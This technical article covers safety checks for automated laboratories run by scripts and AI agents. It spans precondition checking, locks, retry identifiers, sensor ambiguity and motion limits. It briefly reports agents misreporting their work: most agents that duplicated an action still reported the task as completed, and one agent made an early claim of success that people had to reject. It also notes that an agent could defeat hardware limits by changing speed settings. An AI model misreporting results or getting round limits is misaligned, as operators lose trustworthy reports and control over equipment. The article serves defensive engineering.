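If a script sends the arm into the dosing device while the door is closed, RABIT stops at line 7 and the arm does not move. If the script opens the door first but the door sticks, RABIT predicts "open" at line 11, reads "closed" at line 13 and stops at line 15. A tool that recorded "open" as soon as it sent the command would let the arm hit the glass. Lines 13 to 15 depend on devices reporting their state, which some can't do.

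The Hein Lab recommended stopping at the first violation, but Wattoo and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous. An arm that stops while holding a volatile substance leaves the substance where a person may bump into it. In such cases, they suggest moving to a safe condition.

The team drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, the checks in existing scripts and conversations with the researchers. When a rule inferred from the recordings conflicted with the researchers' advice, the team followed the advice. Eleven general rules should apply in most automated laboratories. For example, they forbid closing a door on an arm, picking up an object while already holding one, and heating or shaking an empty container. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that allows liquid to be added to a container only after a solid has been added, and another that allows a container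 into the centrifuge only if a red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

### What RABIT caught and missed

Testing a safety check means attempting the unsafe action, and if the check fails, the test breaks something. The team therefore tested in three stages:

| | Simulator | Low-cost testbed | Real laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of testing | High | Medium | Low |
| Precision of the devices | Low | Medium | High |
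| Accuracy of the results | Low | Medium | High |
| Risk of damage | Low | Medium | High |

The simulator represents each device as a box and checks whether the arm's path crosses one. The testbed has two inexpensive robot arms, a ViperX and a Ned2, with toys and cardboard models in place of the expensive devices. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page from the university group that built it, lists three procedures. In the first, one arm doses, shakes and heats a vial in ten steps. In the second, two arms take turns, and in the third, two arms work at the same time in separate areas.

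RABIT detected every violation that the team staged to trigger a particular rule. In a later, harder test, a collaborator played an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts. The changes fell into four groups.

- **Doors.** The collaborator removed the command that opens the dosing device's door, for instance. RABIT detected every error of this kind.
- **Two arms.** While the ViperX was above a rack of vials, the script sent the Ned2 to a point nearby. The arms collided and RABIT raised no alert.
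- **Missing vial.** The script skipped the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without one. RABIT missed this because the gripper had no sensor to show whether it was holding anything.
- **Wrong coordinates.** Lowering a pickup height from 0.10 to 0.08 drove the arm towards the platform. RABIT caught this when the gripper was empty, but not when it held a vial, because the software did not count the vial as part of the arm's length. The vial hit the platform.

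Another coordinate error had a less obvious effect because the ViperX arm silently skipped any position it could not reach. If a script sent the arm from A to C by way of B to avoid an obstacle, an error that put B out of reach could make the arm go straight from A to C and hit the obstacle. RABIT raised no alert for the skipped move on the testbed, but it detected the collision when the team replayed the script in the simulator.

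RABIT detected 8 of the 16 errors at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the help of the simulator. After the modifications, but without the simulator, the results by severity were:

| Worst likely damage | Errors | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, platforms or inexpensive objects | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

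The first figure, 8 of 16, is the best guide to how well RABIT detects errors its developers have not seen, because they made the modifications after studying these same 16. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues caution against reading their rates as the chance of catching an error in practice. They also report no false alarms, which matters because frequent alarms lead people to switch a system off. Another laboratory at the university had stopped using its safety sensors partly for that reason.

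The collision between the two arms was hard to prevent because each arm reports positions in its own coordinate system. When the team converted both to a shared system, the computed positions were wrong by 3 cm on average, so a check based on them could show a clear gap between two arms that were already touching. The team therefore either let only one arm move at a time, with the other parked and represented as a box, or put a software wall between them so that each had its own space. Neither method needs accurate shared coordinates, but the first prevents the arms from moving simultaneously and the second prevents them from working in the same space.

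RABIT's rule checks added about 0.03 seconds (1.5%) to each command. With the simulator, the delay rose to about 2 seconds (112%), mostly because of the simulator's graphical interface. To set up the rules, one researcher spent about three hours describing the devices, and correcting the description took about four more. One error, a minus sign in a device's position, would have made RABIT check every move against a device in the wrong place.

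### From programmers' errors to agents' errors

Wattoo and colleagues built RABIT to catch human programming errors and did not test it with an agent. The method also applies to agents because RABIT checks the command and the state of the laboratory, regardless of who wrote the command. The small model that dos Reis and Dravid tested on a simulated microscope failed by putting steps in the wrong order, an error similar to those the collaborator created by removing or moving a line.

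RABIT would need three changes to work with an agent. It stops a script by raising a Python exception, which a person then reads. An agent would read the alert itself and might try another action, so the message should state which precondition failed and which action, if any, would satisfy it. RABIT also intercepts commands only from scripts that run through its tracing software. An agent with a shell could contact a device directly, so the check belongs in a tool server that provides the agent's only route to the equipment. Finally, RABIT checks each command against the state it read after the previous one. A script usually sends its next command at once, but an agent may take a minute, and someone may have closed the door by then. A tool for agents should therefore read the relevant variables again just before it acts.

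Newer systems apply the same pattern to agents. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether each call is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment and is physically feasible. For example, it blocks a robot arm from taking the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. After each action, feedback from the equipment updates the recorded state.

Writing the rules by hand takes time, but laboratories already have safety manuals. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to translate written rules into checks that run before each robot action. For example, the model turns a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach into a precondition for pouring: the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance. Such a check can prevent an accident that no limit switch could detect, if the software accurately tracks what is in each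 container.

The translation is not yet reliable enough to use without review. In simulated laboratory tasks, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of cases when an untrained version of the model translated the rules, and in 23.8% when the full system did. For rules from sources not in its training data, the system produced exactly the right condition only 23.1% of the time. It would be sensible to have a model draft the preconditions and somebody who knows the equipment correct them.

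### Checking a whole plan before it starts

RABIT finds an error only when the script reaches it, and by then the experiment may have used up a sample. Another approach is to check the entire program before it runs. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes programs for automated biology laboratories. A state machine controls the agent's work, and its states are stages of planning, such as drafting a procedure, checking the draft, writing code and correcting it. The agent can finish only after the code passes a set of fixed rules covering 22 instruments.

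In one test program, the agent sealed a plate of samples and then tried to add a reagent to it. This order broke the rules, so the state machine moved to its correction stage and the agent swapped the two steps. In another, the agent set a centrifuge to 25,000 g (25,000 times the force of gravity) for 15 minutes, although the rotor's limit was 15,000 g. It then reduced the speed to the limit and left the time unchanged. That protects the rotor but changes the experiment, because the sample gets only 60% of the intended force. Matching the original force multiplied by time would take about 25 minutes, and a biologist should decide whether that is acceptable.

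| | RABIT | BioProAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What the states describe | Doors, arms and containers | Stages of planning |
| When the checks run | Before and after each command | Before the program starts |
| Response to a violation | Stop and alert a person | Return the code to the model for correction |
| Where the developers tested it | Simulator, testbed and laboratory | Simulation |

BioProAgent scored 95.6% for compliance with the physical rules, compared with 21.0% for ReAct, a standard design in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. ReAct had access to the same rule checker but often did not call it, which is a good reason to run a check automatically on every program rather than rely on the model to request it.

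Other results make the state machine look less essential. The same model without any agent framework scored 99.6% for compliance, although it wrote simpler programs and was less than half as accurate as BioProAgent in choosing parameters. The researchers also planted errors in 30 programs. BioProAgent with a fast model corrected 90.0% of the programs, and a stronger reasoning model with no framework corrected 93.3%, one program more. The compliance score comes from the same rules that BioProAgent uses to correct its code, so it can't show whether those rules are complete.

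An advance check also can't detect that a plate is already sealed when it should be open. The two approaches work well together because the advance check finds mistakes in the plan before the experiment uses any material, and the live check finds differences between the plan and the laboratory.

### Two commands at the same time

Precondition checks can fail to enforce a limit when two calls arrive together. If a crystal has received 55 seconds of its 60-second budget and two agents each request 5 more, both calls may read 55 before either updates the total. Both then pass the check, and the crystal receives 65 seconds. A single agent can cause the same problem, because many harnesses let a model make several tool calls at once. Du and colleagues warn that parallel calls can have unpredictable effects on real instruments.

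The remedy is a lock, which only one caller can hold at a time. For the budget, the tool server can take a lock, read the total, compare it with the limit, save the new total and release the lock, all within milliseconds. A longer task needs to hold a lock until it finishes. If an agent opens a door, sends in an arm, withdraws it and closes the door, nobody else should operate that door until the sequence is finished. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the OPC UA industrial standard, similarly says its locks protect a series of changes that leaves the device in a consistent state only when all of them are complete.

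Du and colleagues recommend that each lock on an instrument have four properties:

- An owner, so that other users can see who is in control.
- A scope, such as one motor or the whole beamline.
- An expiry, so that a crashed program does not block the instrument indefinitely.
- A way for an operator to revoke it.

Expiry is the hardest part of a lock to get right. If a lock lasts 60 seconds and a scan takes 30 minutes, the holder has to keep renewing the lock with short messages called heartbeats. The Toronto system of Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues combines heartbeats with claims on the instrument. The harness or tool server should send the heartbeats, because a model may take longer than the expiry time to compose its next call. If the heartbeats stop while a motor is moving, the software should stop the motor or wait for it to finish before giving the lock to anyone else.

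A command can also arrive after its lock has expired. Suppose agent A holds lock number 7 when its model stalls for 90 seconds. The lock expires, and agent B takes lock number 8 and starts to align a sample. When agent A's model recovers, it sends a command to move the stage to 30 mm. The position is within range and nothing is in the way, so the preconditions hold, but the move would ruin agent B's alignment. If every command carries its lock number, the tool server can refuse agent A's command because it carries number 7 and the current lock is number 8.

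Locks can also make agents block each other. If one agent holds the stage and waits for the detector while another holds the detector and waits for the stage, neither can continue. Using one lock for both devices prevents this, as does requiring every program to lock the stage first. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a scheduler that handles such cases. It would allow only one write at a time to each instrument, serve reads from snapshots, and let robots reserve shared space. When several devices must act together, each would confirm it is ready before any starts. According to the paper, this coordinates only the software, and a physical action may be irreversible once it has begun.

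### BAIT MCP and the Queue Server

BAIT MCP, the tool server at the Advanced Photon Source, relies on the Bluesky Queue Server to keep commands from interfering with each other, and opens no EPICS channels itself. Its tools include `read_device` and `set_device`, as well as `add_plan`, which queues a scan, and `run_plan`, which starts one immediately. One version of BAIT MCP can serve dozens of beamlines because the beamlines define their devices and plans in the same format.

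If an agent calls `set_device` during a scan, the Queue Server rejects the call because the scan occupies its single slot. BAIT MCP returns the rejection as a failed call with an explanation, so the agent can wait and try again. Reads still work because BAIT MCP sends them as background tasks, which don't need the slot.

This protection depends on how each client labels its requests. According to Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API*, the reference manual for the Queue Server's commands, a client can run a function in the foreground, which requires an idle server, or in the background, which does not. The manual makes developers responsible for ensuring that background functions do not interfere with a scan. BAIT MCP always runs writes in the foreground, but another client with permission to run a function that moves a motor could run that function in the background and move the motor during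 a scan.

The slot also protects an instrument only while something is running. Gavrilov, Caswell and colleagues explain in *Bluesky Queue Server for Beamline Control at NSLS-II* that several clients can connect at once. An agent might move the stage to 30 mm and then spend ten seconds composing the call that starts its scan. The slot is free during that time, so a colleague's script can move the stage to 10 mm before the scan starts.

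The Queue Server has a separate lock that can close this gap. It meets some of Du and colleagues' recommendations:

| Recommendation | Queue Server lock |
|---|---|
| Owner | A user name, which the client supplies, and an optional note |
| Scope | The queue, the environment that runs plans, or both, but not a single device |
| Expiry | No expiry setting, and the lock survives a restart |
| Revocation | An emergency key, if staff have set one |

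The manual describes a scientist who locks the server before entering the hutch to change a sample, so that agents and remote users cannot interfere. But the lock does not stop a queue that is already running, so the door interlock still has to protect the scientist. The manual states that the lock "is not intended for access control". Gavrilov and colleagues note that in the simplest set-up, clients connect to the server without authentication. An HTTP server in front of it can add authentication and restrict what each user may do.

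BAIT MCP assumes that the Queue Server is the instrument's only controller, so the slot and the lock don't affect a program or person that bypasses the server. Where an instrument has other controllers, Du and colleagues advise enforcing the lock in the control layer or the firmware, which every program has to pass through. The accelerator at Argonne already has a version of this in its control system, where "run-control" values show when a process is changing some hardware and prevent other automated processes from starting.

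A lock should never block a person's stop command. On the Queue Server, a request to pause a running scan fails if the environment is locked and the request does not include the key. The emergency key works only for unlocking, so a colleague who has only that key must unlock the server before pausing the scan. BAIT MCP's `stop_queue` is no quicker, because it lets the current scan finish. Stopping the motion immediately requires a control that does not go through the Queue Server.

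## When the recorded state and the real state differ

A stateful tool relies on a record that can be wrong. After a single action, the agent's command, the software's record, the sensor reading and the physical result can differ from one another.

| Event | Commanded | Recorded | Sensor reading | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stage without an encoder stalls | Move to 30 mm | 30 mm | None | The stage stopped at 22 mm |
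| An encoder slips on its shaft | Move to 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm | The stage went to 28 mm |
| A pipette draws in an air bubble | Dispense 50 µl | 50 µl | None | 40 µl reached the well |
| The network drops a robot's reply | Dispense 50 µl | Failed | None | 50 µl reached the well |

In the first and third rows, the software copied the command into its record. The copy can look like a measurement, as in the motor record's readback field. A tool that returns a position should therefore also return the source of that value, such as "step count" or "encoder".

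A second sensor can correct the motion as well as report it. *Motor Record*, a guide from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, describes a common set-up in which the axis's control path uses one encoder and a separate reading determines whether the motor record retries the move.

### A microscope tip that no sensor can measure

Cheng and colleagues, at Boston College, gave agents a task in which no instrument reading shows the most important variable, the condition of a microscope's tip. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and maps the tiny current that flows between them. The image depends on the last few atoms of the tip. If the tip ends in two points instead of one, features appear twice. Operators can spend hours reshaping the tip by pressing it into the surface or applying voltage pulses, then taking another image to check whether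 it improved.

The Quailbot harness has four general tools (Get, Set, Ramp and Act). For each control, the operator also lists the relevant readings. After every Set, Ramp or Act, the harness takes those readings and passes them to the model before the model chooses its next call, so the check doesn't depend on the model requesting it. If a reading fails, the log records the failure.

A human operator taught the agent the procedures, and the agent saved what it learned as notes. It still needed two corrections in its last supervised run. The team then deliberately spoiled a tungsten tip and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a single prompt. Images contradicted the agent's expectations twice. When a partial scan showed a bump rising towards the tip, the agent withdrew. When an area it expected to be clean contained debris, it moved 50% farther than before. After 70.8 minutes it produced an image that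 resolved the crystal's atoms.

A human expert checked the result afterwards, with the help of a score. A regular lattice produces four bright peaks in the image's Fourier transform, and the score measures how far they stand out:

score = average of (peak height − typical background) ÷ spread of the background

The score rose from 20.7 to 295.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also succeeded without further messages. It used a different tip, took 116 minutes and reached a final score of 79.5. One such run per model shows that the task is possible but is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

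The failures are more useful for anyone designing a tool. The team bent one tip deliberately, and other problems arose by themselves.

| Problem | What the agent noticed | Its explanation or response | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent tip, agent not told | Current spikes, no atoms resolved | A second point on the tip | Rejection of an early claim of success, then a takeover |
| Dirty area of the crystal | No clean region within reach | Replace or reshape the tip | A 120-degree turn of the sample holder |
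| Jammed positioner, agent not told | Strange surfaces after each move | The tip had left the crystal and reached the glue | The diagnosis and a higher drive voltage |
| Jammed positioner, Claude Opus 5 told at the start | The effect of each short move | Shorter moves, with a check after each | The diagnosis |
| Jammed positioner, GPT-5.4 mini told at the start | No clear adjustment to the jam | Longer moves, and no usable tip | The diagnosis and one further message |

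With the bent tip, the current spiked to 3 nanoamperes over a completely smooth area. The agent saw that this was odd but never suspected a bend. The human operator who took over couldn't resolve the full lattice either, so the readings may not have contained enough information to identify the fault. In the dirty-crystal case, the agent failed after 222 minutes. Once the operator had turned the holder, the agent finished in 29 minutes with one mild shake and no voltage pulses, so the tip it had wanted to replace was probably already good.

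The positioner is a piezoelectric motor that carries the tip across the sample in small steps. When it jammed, the agent commanded more travel. The agent later recognised that its record held commands and not physical positions, but it did not identify the jam. The operator then explained the problem and raised the drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts. Even then, three commands of 2,000 steps each moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres in total, or roughly 0.001 nanometres per step. Cheng and colleagues later measured this distance by matching defects in images taken before and after the moves. The agent still delivered a tip that passed the expert's check.

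Ordinary code could make the same comparison after every long move. If the same defects are still in view after thousands of steps, the positioner has hardly moved, and the tool can block further travel and report a probable jam. This would help weaker models most. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 5 received the same prompt about the jam, but GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly commanded between 1,000 and 3,000 steps, while Claude Opus 5 used at most 500.

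Cheng and colleagues note that the agents fell back on explanations from their training with the operator, such as a double tip or a dirty surface. Anthropic reports a similar error at the biotechnology company Genentech, where researchers had to help Claude recognise that errors from foaming protein samples were physical failures, not software bugs. An agent with the wrong explanation may keep changing its code while the sample deteriorates.

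### Lost replies and repeated commands

The last row of the first table needs no mechanical fault. The robot did its job, but the agent received only a timeout. Whether it can safely send the command again depends on the command. Suppose a stage starts at 20 mm and a well starts empty:

| Command | After one execution | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Move by 5 mm | 25 mm | 30 mm, or 10 mm of travel |
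| Move to 25 mm | 25 mm | 25 mm |
| Dispense 50 µl | 50 µl | 100 µl |

A tool can make a relative move safe to repeat by saving the target position. To move a stage 5 mm from 20 mm, it reads the position once and saves the target of 25 mm. It must reuse that target on a retry. If it reads the position again after the stage has moved, it will get 25 mm and send the stage to 30 mm. Dispensing can't be made safe to repeat this way unless the robot can measure how much liquid is already in the well.

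The obvious precaution is to check the device before resending a command. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) found that a wrapper that did this substantially reduced duplicate actions. But the check helps only if the first command has already taken effect or never will, and the command may still be waiting in a queue.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on 25,930 simulated tasks, such as charging a customer or sending an email. When a service had acted and only its reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked whether it had happened before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

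Better reasoning can't remove this problem, as Li proves by comparing two situations. In the first, the original request is lost, so the agent can finish the task only by sending another, which we assume it always does within a time T. In the second, the original request will run after a delay longer than T plus the time an effect takes to show up in a reading. The agent can observe only the same things in both situations before it resends, so it resends in both, and in the second the action happens twice.

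Waiting solves the problem if the delay has a known upper limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, the action ran exactly once in 43% of cases when the software waited 60 seconds before checking, and in 99% when it waited 120 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait brought the figure only to 84%.

A laboratory can often set the limit itself. If a robot discards any command it has not started within 10 seconds, a dispense takes at most 5 seconds, and the balance settles in 3, then a balance reading after 10 + 5 + 3 = 18 seconds shows conclusively whether the dispense happened. Li's proof applies to instruments, but the percentages don't, because the services tested were simulated software.

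Some client libraries automatically retry a command after a timeout, before reporting any error to the model. In Li's tests, these retries cut the rate of exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. A laboratory should turn them off for every command that is unsafe to repeat.

### Request identifiers and job records

A request identifier lets the receiving software recognise a repeat. The harness gives each intended action its own identifier, and the tool server carries out each identifier at most once. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, hold that a retry is justified in only two circumstances: such an identifier protects it, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. Applied to the 50-microlitre dispense, their analysis gives these volumes:

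| Fate of the first request | Resend with the same identifier | Resend with a new identifier | Do not resend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran and never will | 50 µl | 50 µl | 0 µl |
| It is waiting and will run later | 50 µl | 100 µl | 50 µl |
| It ran, and the reply went missing | 50 µl | 100 µl | 50 µl |

Only the first column of the table is correct in every row. In Li's tests, letting every write operation accept an identifier reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. After delays, agents resent 432 requests with their original identifiers, and none caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had omitted or changed the identifier.

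It is better for the harness to attach the identifier than for the model to choose it, because the wording of the prompt can affect the model's choice. In one *RetryBench* test, the prompt contained a valid identifier and an invalid one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid one in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models chose correctly every time.

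Measurements that take minutes or hours need a record that outlasts the conversation. Du and colleagues warn that if a harness tracks a background job only in its own memory, it loses the job when it crashes. They want the accepted request, its identity and its eventual outcome kept in durable storage, and they want the harness to check that record before resubmitting anything. The Queue Server already provides part of this at beamlines that use it. According to Bluesky, the server always answers a status request, and its answer includes identifiers for the running item and the plan history. A tool server can compare these with the values it saved before the timeout.

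The Model Context Protocol now has an extension for long jobs, which began as an experimental feature in November 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server can answer a tool call with a task identifier, and the harness asks for the result later. The server must store the task before it sends the identifier, and the specification advises harnesses to save the identifier to disk. Three details matter for an instrument:

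- The server creates the identifier and sends it in its first reply. If that reply goes missing, the harness has nothing to ask about. A tool can close this gap by also accepting the harness's own request identifier and offering a way to look up jobs by it.
- The status "completed" also covers a tool call that returned an error, so it does not show that the measurement succeeded.
- A server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it need not stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the motor may still be moving.

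### Recording "unknown"

A database can save an identifier and make the corresponding change in one indivisible step, but a robot has to record an action and perform it separately. If the tool server crashes after it logs "started" and before it logs "finished", the liquid may be in the pipette, in the well or still in the bottle. Du and colleagues warn that stable identifiers do not guarantee that an external action happens exactly once.

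The task statuses in the protocol don't include "unknown", so the tool has to keep that value itself. In this sketch, the robot has a balance under the plate:

```
dispense(request_id, well, volume_uL):
    if request_id is in the log:       return its logged status
    if volume_in[well] is "unknown":   refuse
    log request_id as "started"
    volume_in[well] = "unknown"
    dispense the liquid
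    volume_in[well] = volume calculated from the balance
    log request_id as "finished"
```

The tool saves each change to disk and holds a lock during the first four steps. It marks the well as unknown before it dispenses, so the record is still correct after a crash at any later point. The well also stays marked as unknown if the balance doesn't respond. The tool should refuse a request that has a known identifier but a different volume, since that is a new request reusing an old identifier.

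An unknown value blocks only the actions that depend on it. The agent can still work on other wells, read sensors and stop the robot. A new measurement or a person can supply the value, but the agent should have no tool that simply overwrites it, because an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to use one.

The crystal's exposure budget doesn't need an "unknown" value, because the tool subtracts the full exposure before the shutter opens. No similar assumption is safe for the dispense, because 0 and 100 microlitres would both ruin the assay.

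A missing reading is also not evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, an empty error log doesn't show that a system is healthy if the program that collects errors has stopped. Du and colleagues recommend separate entries for an observation that found nothing wrong, an unavailable sensor, a lack of access and a failed attempt to collect data.

Li's results suggest that models handle uncertainty better when they cannot check an outcome than when the check is misleading. When a service offered no way to look up the outcome, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could look up the outcome, they duplicated the action in about 30% of cases because they relied on a reading that could not yet show the effect. In another test, Li added software that told the model it would verify the outcome before any repeat. GPT-6 Sol then asked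 for human help less often, and its rate of duplicates after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. A tool should report that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

The agent's final report is not a reliable way to detect the problem either. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases in which they had duplicated an action.

### A camera on the pipette

Pipetting robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 record the pressure in each channel and can detect a bubble or a blockage. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, has no such sensor, so it runs its program and reports success even if no liquid moved. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) added checks from outside the robot.

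Before a run, AEGIS uses a language model to compare the robot's program with 22 written rules, such as using a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. It found the error in all 13 programs where the team had planted one. This check can't detect a missing tip or an air bubble, because neither changes the program.

During the run, a webcam takes four images for each well, as the pipette draws up liquid, carries it, dispenses it and moves away. A statistical model built from 26 normal sequences measures how unusual each new sequence is. In a test on recorded images, this model caught 23 of 36 failures but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. AEGIS therefore sends the images of flagged wells to Claude Opus 4.7 for examination, and only Claude's verdict can pause the robot.

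Setty and colleagues then staged each failure five times on a real robot:

| Failure | Caught when Claude sees only suspicious wells | Caught when Claude sees every well |
|---|---|---|
| No tip attached | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

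Rates based on five trials are imprecise, since a result of 3 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The team could not reliably create air bubbles in live runs, and the statistical model caught only one of six in the recorded images. Showing Claude every well raises the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33.

AEGIS took about 9.5 seconds to request a pause, and the robot stopped an average of 13.3 seconds after the failed dispense. If a program uses the same tip for several wells, the next well may already be contaminated by then. AEGIS also calibrates itself on the first six wells of each run, assuming they are normal. One bad well among them has little effect on the calibration, but if a bottle is empty from the start, all six could be bad.

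### Physical states that give the same readings

Seeing every well did not improve Claude's result for "no liquid drawn up". After a dispense, a tip that has emptied properly looks the same as one that never held any liquid, and Claude tended to accept the harmless explanation. The image taken during transit does distinguish them, because only the tip that drew up liquid is full at that point.

Let r(s) be all the readings that the software receives when the instrument is in state s. If a safe state s₁ and a dangerous state s₂ give the same readings, then

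r(s₁) = r(s₂)

and any check that uses only those readings gives the same answer for both. It either refuses the safe state or accepts the dangerous one. A more capable model doesn't help, since it receives the same numbers. If one dispense in 200 contains a bubble and the camera image is the same with or without it, the chance of a bubble after a normal-looking image is still one in 200.

To tell the two states apart, the software needs a different reading, which can come from another moment, as with the tip in transit, or from another sensor. Setty and colleagues propose a camera above the plate to detect water, which is nearly invisible in a clear tip seen from the side. The software can also make a test movement. If a stepper motor's count is 30 mm but the stage travels only 22 mm back to a reference switch at zero, the motor has lost steps. The test has to be safe in both states, so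 a stage that might be touching a detector should not start by moving towards it.

The software cannot detect some differences between the recorded state and the real one. For example, an optical microscope showed the bend in Cheng and colleagues' tip, but the agent had no access to one. In such cases, a person has to inspect the equipment, or the system's design has to prevent the undetected state from causing harm.

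A new sensor removes only some of the ambiguity. A microlitre of water weighs about a milligram, so the balance in the sketch can easily distinguish 50 microlitres from 100. But it would give the same 50-milligram reading if the robot had drawn from the wrong bottle of a similar liquid.

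## Limits on motion

A stage can hit something even when every reading is correct, because it needs distance to stop. A position limit therefore works only together with limits on speed and acceleration. A force limit reduces the damage if the stage still hits something. In the following examples, a stage travels along one axis at up to 10 mm/s, and the front of a detector is at 42 mm.

### Position, speed, acceleration and force

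The EPICS motor record has fields for three of these four quantities:

| Quantity | Fields | Response to an excessive value | Protection below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | `HLM` and `LLM` in user coordinates, `DHLM` and `DLLM` on the dial scale | Sets the flag `LVIO` and does not move the motor | Controller's soft limits, limit switches |
| Speed | `VMAX` | Silently lowers the speed to `VMAX` | Controller's speed limit |
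| Acceleration | `ACCL` in seconds, or `ACCS` in mm/s² | None, because the record has no maximum | Controller's acceleration limit |
| Force | None | None | Current limit in the motor drive, or a force sensor |

The Advanced Photon Source manual adds that a `VMAX` of zero turns off the speed check. If `VMAX` is 10 mm/s and the agent requests 15 mm/s, the motor moves at 10 mm/s and no error is reported. If the shutter stays open during the scan, each millimetre of the sample receives 50% more X-rays than the agent planned. As with the laser's power, the tool should refuse such a request.

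A motor's force depends on its current. The small motor in the earlier example pushed with about 380 newtons, and limiting it to a quarter of the torque would reduce that to about 95. But a motor with less torque also brakes less sharply, so a lower force limit can lengthen the stopping distance.

### Stopping distance

Suppose 0.2 seconds pass between the moment the stage reaches a switch and the moment it starts to brake, and the stage then slows at 20 mm/s²:

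stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

10 × 0.2 + 10² ÷ (2 × 20) = 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 mm

A switch at 37 mm stops the stage no later than 41.5 mm, half a millimetre short of the detector. The soft limit should be at about 36 mm so that ordinary moves end before the switch. Schneider Electric's *Positioning Limits*, a guide for machine builders, likewise requires the controller's limits to act before any safety switches wired to the drive. The controller's limits do not replace those switches.

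If stopping the stage depended on a language model that takes 10 seconds to reply, the stage would travel 100 mm before it began to brake.

The switch position is correct for only one combination of speed and deceleration. At 20 mm/s, the stopping distance is 4 + 10 = 14 mm, so the stage would not stop until 51 mm. The switch at 37 mm protects the detector only at speeds up to about 10.7 mm/s. An agent that can raise `VMAX`, or set it to zero, can therefore make the hardware switch ineffective without altering the switch itself.

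Low acceleration can be as dangerous as high acceleration. `ACCL` is the time the motor takes to speed up or slow down, 0.5 seconds in this example. An agent might raise it to 2 seconds to reduce vibration. If the controller uses the same setting when it stops at a switch, the stage takes 10 mm to stop instead of 2.5 mm and hits the detector. A tool that exposes this setting needs both a minimum and a maximum value for it.

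The right place for a soft limit also depends on how the software enforces it. The motor record checks the target in advance. The controller described in Aerotech's *SoftwareLimitSetup Parameter* by default detects a violation only after the axis has passed the limit, though staff can turn on a check of the target. Galil, another controller maker, says its controller starts a normal deceleration at the limit, so the axis overshoots. With such a limit at 36 mm, our stage would stop at 38.5 mm even without any delay, and it would hit the switch on the way. To prevent that, the limit would have to be at 34.5 mm or lower.

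Jogging has no target to check, so the motor record uses a margin of one second's travel. If the soft limit is 36 mm and the stage jogs at 10 mm/s, the record begins stopping the stage at 26 mm. With this stage's delay and braking, this margin is enough at speeds up to 32 mm/s.

### Soft limits that are off or in the wrong place

A soft limit is useful only if the software has the correct position. After a power cut, many motors have to home, which means searching for a reference switch, and until then the position may be wrong. Aerotech's software limits do not act until the axis has homed. Sluiter (2008), in *Re: Motor home status* on the EPICS mailing list, suggested that users who want to home a motor regardless of its limits temporarily disable them by setting both dial limits to zero. A program that set both limits to zero to hold an axis still would therefore remove the limits.

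Restarting equipment can also change a limit. Motoman's *MLX100 Changing Soft Limits on Gateway Card* states that, on one robot controller, limits changed on the configuration screen return to their defaults when the power is cycled. If a technician narrows the range to protect a new detector, the default range returns at the next restart.

Calibration can change the physical position of a limit in less obvious ways. If staff relabel a position in user coordinates by changing the offset, the motor record adjusts the user limits to keep them in the same physical place, but a copy of the limit in the tool server doesn't change. If staff relabel the dial scale, the dial limits keep their numbers and the physical boundary moves. Changing the step size doesn't update the limits either, although according to the manual it should. If somebody enters half the true step size, a limit of 36 mm allows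 72 mm of real travel.

Backlash correction can take a stage beyond its target. To compensate for play in the screw, the motor record can make the stage approach every target from the same side. If it approaches from the high side with a 1 mm correction, a move to 36 mm goes to 37 mm first and hits the limit switch. The record narrows its own range to allow for this, but a range check in a tool server does so only if its developer included the correction.

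Even widely used code can contain mistakes in its limits. A 2016 correction to the EPICS motor record fixed a jog check that used the wrong coordinate system, so it checked the wrong end of travel on an axis with a reversed direction. *RHLM, RLLM* (Bögershausen, 2023) fixed code that did not allow for a negative step size when converting limits from motor steps. Staff can catch errors like these by moving the stage slowly towards each limit with the detector removed.

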